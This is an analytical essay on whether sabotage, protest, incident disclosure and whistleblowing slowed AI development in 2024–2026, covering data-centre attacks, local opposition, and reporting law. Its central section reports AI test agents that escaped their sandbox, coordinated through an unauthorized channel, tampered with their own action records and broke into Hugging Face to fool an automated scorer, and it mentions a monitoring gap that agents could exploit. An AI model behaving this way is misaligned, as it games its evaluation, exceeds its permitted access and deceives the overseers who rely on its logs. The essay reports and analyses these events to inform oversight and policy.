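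The RAND analysts called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive, and worried that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance starts the coercion, and that sabotage in response can be proportionate self-defence. They argue that rivals would have reasons to attack with or without MAIM, so it is better to agree on limited steps beforehand. Otherwise, a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might go straight to a preventive war.

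An agreed escalation ladder would probably prevent some misunderstandings, but it can't make the victim accept the attacker's reasons. A state that considers its project defensive will see even a limited attack as aggression and may respond with something worse. The ladder is also easier to respect when both sides still have peaceful relations to protect, but attacks on data centres in 2026 took place during a war.

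Two of the RAND analysts have since worked on alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict and partly to protect its technological progress. They take inspiration from developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

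This is nearly the opposite of keeping projects vulnerable. If an attack would achieve little, nobody has much reason to launch one, and a false alarm is less likely to end in disaster. Resilience therefore suits people who mainly fear war between the United States and China, but those who mainly fear losing control of AI may like it much less, because it would protect dangerous projects along with harmless ones.

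## Attacks on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

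These strikes were acts of war. Iran was retaliating against countries that host American forces, not trying to slow unsafe AI. When it hit an Amazon site in Bahrain again on 21 July, it said the company provided cloud services for American military intelligence, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). The strikes are therefore evidence only about repair, relocation and escalation.

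### Repair and relocation in the Gulf

AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate clusters of data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The March strikes took two of the UAE's three zones offline. Bahrain lost one zone in March and a second in April, which shut down the whole region. At the end of April, AWS expected repairs in the UAE to take several months, and its status page still listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

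On 15 September AWS gave up on recovering any data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that work on the other two UAE zones was continuing. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

Customers recovered much faster than the data centres did. The ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery company Talabat and the news site EnterpriseAM were running again soon after the first strikes. EnterpriseAM moved to another AWS region and restored missing data from its own systems. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that most of AWS's customers in Bahrain had left before the region went offline in April.

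So an attack can put a data centre out of use for most of a year but interrupt the work done there for only a few days. AI training would probably be harder to move than a delivery app, because a large training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips close together, and few companies have that many idle. But a developer could keep copies of a partly trained model elsewhere and continue from the latest one once it found enough chips. There is no public sign that any leading AI company was training a frontier model at the damaged sites, so the strikes don't show how long a frontier training run would take to recover.

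### The threat to Stargate UAE

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi for use by OpenAI and others. The video showed a map of the site, whose location was not publicly known. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* notes that the threatened strike did not occur.

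Construction continued. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* quotes an executive at a state-owned AI company as saying that work "never stopped". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that analysts also saw no broad stoppages in the Gulf. Before the war, the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, and in October the builders still expected to deliver them by the end of the year.

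The threat had more effect on what the UAE plans to build next. Stargate is the first fifth of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, which could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that officials were revising the plan, and four of them expected a network of sites across the country instead of a single campus (The Straits Times, 2026, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). Officials were also considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The plan isn't final, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned.

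Dispersing and burying the Emirati data centres would make them harder to destroy, but also harder to inspect if states ever agreed to limit AI development. Iran responded to the threat of attack in much the same way when it put its enrichment plant at Fordow inside a mountain. These measures would also make the data centres more expensive. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told EnterpriseAM that the economics of building in the Gulf now look more uncertain. Insurance costs have risen sharply, and a consultant reported that several developers' boards had become more cautious about new investment there. Even so, Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030.

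Both sides attacked data centres. Holistic Resilience, a non-profit that tracks air strikes, counted at least two in Tehran that the United States and Israel had targeted by March. Hendrycks and colleagues place physical attacks on data centres near the top of their escalation ladder, but in this war such attacks began on the second day. They are poor evidence of whether an isolated strike on a data centre would start a war, since the fighting had already begun, but they suggest that data centres quickly become ordinary targets once a war has started. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament was still threatening anyone in the region who gave money, land or energy to AI companies that he accused of aiding attacks on Iran.

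### The building site in Amsterdam

In July 2026 activists threw rubber balls filled with a corrosive liquid at the foundations of a data centre under construction in Amsterdam. The Dutch branch of Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement, claimed responsibility. The activists hoped to make the concrete and steel decay faster, according to CNews' *Стройплощадку дата-центра Microsoft закидали «бомбочками» с кислотой, чтобы ускорить коррозию арматуры*, a Russian article based on reports in The Register and the Dutch newspaper NRC.

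Their spokesman said that data centres and AI worsen the climate crisis and help Israel against the Palestinians. The group also objected to job losses and to the use of artists' work without permission. It did not mention the risk of losing control of AI. Unlike Iran, these activists wanted fewer AI data centres, so their attack is a fairer test of whether damaging one slows construction.

The attack apparently didn't delay construction. The developer, Pure Data Centres (Pure DC), said that the attack had no effect and that it would take legal action against the participants. Pure DC has reason not to admit a delay, but The Register also doubted that the method would work. Even a serious delay would have affected only a small part of the industry. Pure DC's *Pure Data Centres launches new Amsterdam data centre fully leased* (2025) describes three towers with 26 megawatts of computer halls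 each. The total of 78 megawatts is less than a tenth of the 1 gigawatt planned for Stargate UAE. Dutch media name Microsoft as the only tenant, and Microsoft could rent space elsewhere. Extinction Rebellion told NRC that it planned similar attacks on other sites.

### Attacks on people, and the search for covert sabotage

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of a threat from a man once involved with Stop AI, a protest group. In April 2026 another man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and said he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI.

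The attack on Altman's home is the clearest case of violence by someone who feared what advanced AI would do. It is also an extreme example of the unilateralist's curse, since many people share that fear and one of them acted on it violently. There is no sign that the attack delayed OpenAI's work. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, condemned it. The same month, someone in Indianapolis fired shots at the front door of a city councillor who had supported a data centre.

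No one has publicly confirmed a case of covert sabotage meant to slow an AI project because of its dangers. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a company would blame successful sabotage on bad luck, and a company that discovered it might keep quiet to avoid embarrassment.

The nearest confirmed case had a different motive. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. Chinese media reported that he was unhappy with how the company allocated computing resources. ByteDance said rumours of tens of millions of dollars in damage were greatly exaggerated and that its commercial models were unaffected. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The case shows that an insider can interfere with AI training unnoticed for a while, but ByteDance identified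 him and continued its work.

### How destructive protest affects support

An attack that delays nothing might still help or harm a cause by changing what people think of it. Two sets of experiments by overlapping teams seem to have opposite results.

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, three of them preregistered, in which participants learned about a movement that used either moderate tactics or extreme ones, such as vandalism or blocking a highway. In one experiment, an animal-rights group either demonstrated peacefully or broke into an animal-testing facility. Extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five, largely regardless of participants' politics or earlier views on the issue. Participants saw the extreme actions as immoral and identified less with the people who took them.

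*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement, using two online experiments with 2,772 participants in all, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description never changed, and a second group, whose tactics and aims varied. When the second group used radical tactics such as property destruction, participants saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison and supported it more. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

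Both results can be true because they measure support for different groups. Destruction reduces support for the group that carries it out, while a peaceful group may gain support if people can tell the two groups apart. By that reasoning, PauseAI could benefit from being compared with a man who throws petrol bombs, provided the public doesn't think he speaks for PauseAI. Its condemnation of the attack may have helped the public make that distinction. An anonymous attack is riskier because the public may blame everyone who has warned about AI.

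An attack can also increase support for a moderate group without helping its cause. If it makes people like PauseAI slightly more but makes them doubt that AI is dangerous, it has probably backfired. The experiments can't show whether this would happen with AI, because they were about other causes and measured opinions soon after people read a short description.

Outside the laboratory, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%. The change was small, the study had no comparison group to rule out other causes, and the protesters had disrupted traffic rather than destroyed anything.

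### Permits, votes and courts

People who openly oppose data centres have stopped or delayed far more construction than any known saboteur. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counted 20 American projects worth $98 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. It counted at least 75, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, the most in any quarter since the count began in 2023, according to Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026).

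These totals combine cancelled projects with ones that may be only a few months late, and the dollar values come from developers' plans, which can be inflated. Using a stricter measure, Heatmap, an energy news and research company, counted at least 25 American projects cancelled after local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024. Together they would have used roughly 4.7 gigawatts, about 60 times the capacity of the Amsterdam site.

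Opponents succeed because officials or judges can reject projects. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a plan for up to 37 data centres, because the county had not given residents proper notice. The developers appealed. The same month, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large proposed data centre project. Annexation would have given the site access to city water. The developer then redesigned the project to need much less water and pursued it outside the city limits.

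Project Blue shows why the net delay to AI is smaller than these totals suggest. A company that loses in one county can build in another, or in a country more eager to host it. A rule covering a wider area leaves fewer alternatives, though it may not stop projects already under way. Amsterdam imposed a moratorium on new data centres and extensions in 2025, but the American company Equinix had already submitted plans for another large data centre. More than 500 people have joined a campaign against the Equinix project, according to DutchNews (2026).

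Most of these campaigners are not trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. Transcend's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* describes a study in which concern about AI's environmental impact was the best predictor of people's willingness to act, and concern about extinction was the weakest. A campaign about water or electricity may therefore end when the developer solves that problem, even if the data centre will train the same models. Its supporters may also not object if the project moves elsewhere. But local campaigners can get a binding decision without persuading anyone that AI is dangerous, and they can be open about what they are doing with the people they need to persuade.

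## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and its disclosure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. The break-in is a good case for asking whether disclosure slows AI, because a real danger became public within days and OpenAI paused some of its training soon afterwards. It was not sabotage, since no one meant it to slow a project.

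### How the facts came out

Hugging Face was the first to tell the public about the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an AI agent system had accessed some of its internal datasets and credentials. The company did not yet know which AI model the agents were using, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

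At first, OpenAI also did not know that its own agents were the attackers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes what happened next, based on a talk by OpenAI staff. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI then realised that the attackers were its own agents, and said so publicly the next day.

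OpenAI learned the truth from a private exchange, and its own alert would probably have led it to Hugging Face even without the public notice. But the notice made the incident much harder to keep quiet, since without it the two companies could have settled the matter between themselves.

OpenAI's first account was partly wrong. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to get the solutions to the test. It then gave about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work to METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. They concluded in August that the agents already knew how to produce the answers, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer into accepting them.

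METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages through an unauthorized channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7–13 July. OpenAI covered the rest in its own report, published the same day, which contained the more embarrassing facts. An internal team had noticed the message channel in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff on call decided the test could continue. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), by OpenAI, adds that the leaders handling a related problem on 5 July did not know the channel existed. The July announcement had mentioned none of this, perhaps because OpenAI had not yet pieced it together.

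### Incidents that came out late

Hugging Face caught its intruders within days, but some other victims learned of break-ins only when others told them. An AI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported that those tests went back to April. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that Meta disclosed a similar case about a week later and attributed it to a mistake by an outside testing company.

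The timing suggests that OpenAI's admission encouraged the other two, by giving them a reason to search their own records and sparing them from being the first to confess. OpenAI also kept searching. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

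Late disclosure keeps a victim from closing the security hole while the intruder is still active, but a delay is sometimes sensible. On 22 October, METR and Redwood published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Publishing that before OpenAI could fix it would have helped attackers. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood have not checked.

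### The pauses and what caused them

Several of these pauses concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Astra was the next model OpenAI planned to release.

| What stopped | When | Reason given | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research runs in which models could run code or reach the internet | From July | The break-in | Resumed one by one under new controls |
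| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, made public on 18 August | The break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Ended |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same two reasons | Resumed |
| Astra work that did not meet new security rules | From 7 August | Astra's hacking ability | Astra came out on 3 September |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments and outside hacking tests | Several weeks, made public on 31 August | Better security and alignment | Training pause lasted several weeks |
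| OpenAI's training and tool use for its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Another model had reached the internet | Ended |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Reported on 28 September | It did not reliably stay within its authorised task | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |

OpenAI began stopping test runs on 19 July because of a discovery inside the company, before it knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's public notice three days earlier had not prompted a pause because OpenAI did not know the notice was about its own agents.

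The reasons for the two-week pause in August are less clear. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited both the break-in and Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) emphasised the break-in, while SiliconANGLE described the pause as a response to Astra. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) suggested a third influence, a letter of 10 August in which Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that did not slow down.

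OpenAI did not say when the pause began, but on 18 August it described the two weeks as already over, so they had probably begun by 4 August. Sanders wrote on 10 August. OpenAI did not decide until the night of 6 August that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in its safety rules, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The break-in was therefore probably the main reason for starting the pause, though OpenAI may have had early results for Astra by then, and two weeks of bad publicity may have made the decision easier.

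Astra had no part in the break-in, and the separate restrictions on it came from tests of its capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over concerns about its capabilities. Anthropic had once promised to pause if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February.

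OpenAI paused training in September because of a new incident, in which a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer, but OpenAI's dates don't fit that account. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, according to OpenAI, training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore began on 20 September, several days before the disclosure about the websites.

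OpenAI spent those 11 days having teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet, two months after the break-in and after weeks of security work. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found, then resumed training. This is a small example of what Grace hoped extra time would allow, though 11 days was hardly long enough to establish whether the agents had become trustworthy.

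By its own account, OpenAI acted in each case on something it had found out for itself. A company has an interest in saying that it acted on evidence rather than under pressure, but the dates mostly support OpenAI's account. Publicity may have had more effect outside the company.

### How much time the pauses bought

Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI announced that it would slow the release. Because OpenAI had not published a planned date, that decision could have delayed Astra by anywhere from a few days to nearly four weeks. The two main training pauses totaled 25 days. Smaller training runs continued in August, but the largest run waited longer, and OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. A reasonable guess is that OpenAI lost three weeks to two months.

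Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra added little to OpenAI's delay, because the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, the most capable model it had offered, in November, four months after the break-in. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the new model beat the September version of Astra by 5.2% on a test of agents and cost less than a third as much to run. It is also the first public OpenAI model that the company rates "High" for its ability to speed up AI development.

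Rivals slowed down only a little. Anthropic paused some of its own training but released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. Elon Musk's AI company released Grok 4.6 in August. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic had been about level in February, and if they still were, the net delay was probably shorter than OpenAI's own, perhaps a few weeks at most. There was still some net delay because both companies held back some work at about the same time, which sabotage of either one would not have achieved.

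### Investigations and the White House accord

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. But Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

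On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The promises have no legal force. Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force".

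The accord was partly a result of a summer of incidents, the most serious being the break-in. It also followed a public call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow frontier AI development, an Anthropic researcher's resignation, and a July letter from more than a thousand AI company employees asking for a slowdown. Sam Altman had already promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators more access. The accord extended a weaker version of that promise to companies that had not volunteered, but it did not limit the speed of development.

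### What the law would have required

No federal law generally requires AI developers to tell the public about dangerous behaviour by their models, as CNA explains. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but OpenAI and Hugging Face were both private. State data breach laws apply only when certain kinds of personal information leak.

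California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, comes closest. Since January 2026 it has required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe, but developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls or monitoring. This requirement applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

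The break-in probably met this definition. The agents tampered with the records of their own actions, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not obedience. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer rather than the company, or that the risk of catastrophe had not grown. The second argument would be awkward because OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". But SB 53 keeps such reports confidential, so filing one would not have informed the public. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, very little for a company of OpenAI's size.

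| Rule | Status in July 2026 | Time allowed after discovery | Deadline, counted from 20 July | Covers the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days | 4 August | Probably |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | 23 July | Probably, once in force |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force | 5 days for a serious cyber breach | 25 July | Unclear |
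| AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill | Before Congress | 7 days | 27 July | Probably, if passed |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. It defines these mainly by results such as death, serious property damage or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and the break-in caused nothing that serious. A voluntary code of practice adds the five-day limit for reporting serious cyber breaches. But the model that led the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never put on the European market, so it is uncertain whether the duty to report applied.

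Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, less than three weeks before the break-in. The bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would pass the most serious ones to congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Commerce would decide which models and incidents count, so the bill's reach would depend on rules that have yet to be written. Senators have also considered a "duty of care" that would require developers to show they had taken reasonable precautions. Such a duty could have prevented the break-in, but it would not require developers to disclose one.

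OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly on 21 July, before any of these deadlines. The rules would have led to an earlier disclosure only if the deadline had been counted from an earlier warning. Seven days from the alarm of 27 June would have been 4 July, and the agents found their first Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, so a report to the government might have arrived in time to prevent the attack. But employees who thought the alarm too minor to stop a test would probably not have reported it to the government. A useful rule would therefore have to specify which near misses must be reported, and leave less to the judgement of the people running the test.

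These rules also send reports to governments rather than to victims. A confidential report to California would not have alerted the Australian government about its Medicare portal. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of how to put SB 53 into practice, says that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Illinois has since passed a law similar to those in California and New York.

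### Where disclosure may have backfired

All of these deadlines start at discovery, and the FTC can pursue a company that conceals dangers it knows about. A developer that never searches its records therefore has less to report or conceal. OpenAI searched its records and, as a result, has told more than 100 organisations that they might have a complaint against it. A rival that searched less thoroughly would seem safer. There is no public evidence that any company has stopped searching, but such evidence would be very hard to find.

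Fear of lawsuits could also make companies publish less. Forlini found OpenAI's August report less technical than the one Hugging Face had published in July. OpenAI's report had 37 pages but no code, and it left out the instructions that OpenAI had given the agents. Leaving out some of the detail was probably wise, because a detailed account of a successful attack is a data hazard in Bostrom's sense. OpenAI also published several of the agents' messages in a separate post, and METR and Redwood's analysis was 91 pages long. OpenAI disclosed the September escape within about five days, so it does not seem to have become more secretive about new incidents so far.

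The disclosure advertised a capability as well as a danger. In its July announcement, OpenAI spoke of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited defenders to apply for access to its models. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in the same announcement that every defender should have broad access to AI. Hugging Face's use of AI to detect and study the intrusion supports their case. But the same case can easily be used to argue for building such models faster, especially as OpenAI also warned that other developers would soon catch up.

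OpenAI used the incident in marketing its next model. In *GPT-6 Astra*, it reported a new test, inspired by the break-in, of whether a model given an impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Less than a month later, OpenAI shelved Astra's successor for failing to stay within its authorised task, so Astra's result gave little assurance about later models. Trump said that the United States would not put on the brakes. He was arguing for racing despite the incidents, and there is no public sign that any developer sped up because of them.

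The most worrying sign of backfire is that OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI fired her over access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for her work.

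OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns. It says all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator. It also says it agrees with their public letter, which urged it to keep working with outside researchers. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, but outsiders have not seen OpenAI's evidence.

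The firings may discourage other employees from talking to investigators, even if OpenAI is right about the rules. METR and Redwood relied on conversations with OpenAI's staff as well as on transcripts. Employees who saw METR's main contact lose his job will probably hesitate to explain anything a lawyer has not approved, and the next investigators may get records that no one is willing to interpret for them.

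## Employees of AI companies who spoke out, 2024–2026

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. An employee can tell outsiders what the company has not agreed to share, but she may lose her job or her savings for doing so. She also has to decide whom to tell and how much to tell them.

### Kokotajlo and "A Right to Warn"

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI wanted departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he had nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

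OpenAI backed down in May, after the news site Vox reported on the agreements. It said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. It also dropped the clause from its departure papers and released most former employees from promises they had already made. Few disclosures have worked so quickly. Journalists had the documents, so OpenAI could not dispute their contents, and dropping the clause did not delay any products. The disclosure also gave rivals no information about OpenAI's models.

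That June, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies for four commitments in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Companies would stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would also let employees voice concerns openly as long as trade secrets stayed protected, and would not punish anyone who published confidential information about a risk after other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that employees should try an anonymous channel first once a good one existed.

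Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the June 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. All thirteen complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks they feared were legal.

OpenAI changed its policy before the letter came out, so the letter can't have caused the change. It may have had more influence on legislators. A federal bill introduced 11 months after the letter would protect employees who report serious dangers as well as those who report violations of law, which would address the signatories' main complaint.

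In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, a signatory, explains what employees could safely reveal by distinguishing trade secrets, which another organisation could use to copy a system, from the much larger body of confidential information. An employee could therefore reveal that managers had dismissed a failed safety test without explaining how the model works. But news of a capability can help rivals even if it doesn't reveal any method.

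### The warnings before the break-in

Some months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees told senior executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to a *New York Times* article reprinted by DT Next, the employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them.

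The reporters had seen the messages, so they did not have to rely on anyone's memory of who had warned whom. But the article doesn't describe the monitoring the employees wanted, so it is hard to tell whether that monitoring would have stopped the agents. It might at least have made someone act on the agents' unauthorised message channel, which an OpenAI team noticed in late May. The warnings may also look better in hindsight than they did at the time, because a large company receives many warnings and newspapers look for the ones that came true.

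Other employees had raised concerns before these two. In a report carried by NDTV, five people familiar with OpenAI said that staff had taken security concerns to its leaders and board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. In 2023 Aschenbrenner, who later wrote "Situational Awareness", warned in an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" that China could infiltrate the company.

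In August 2026, the month after the break-in, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. Years of internal warnings had apparently not led to a response that large.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

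Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in public to sound reasonable, but admit their fears in private. According to the Turkish translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the danger. He thought people at Anthropic understood it, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies, which he thought the Hugging Face break-in had made more feasible. Preventing a global race might take a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

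He published no documents and did not accuse Anthropic of any particular breach. In an interview reported by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what would come later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that he found the company's safety efforts sincere. He had come to believe that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

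These statements seem to contradict his charge of irresponsibility, unless he thinks joining the race is itself irresponsible. They also mean that an investigator would have had no particular misconduct to look for.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Several other current employees also supported Coxon's post.

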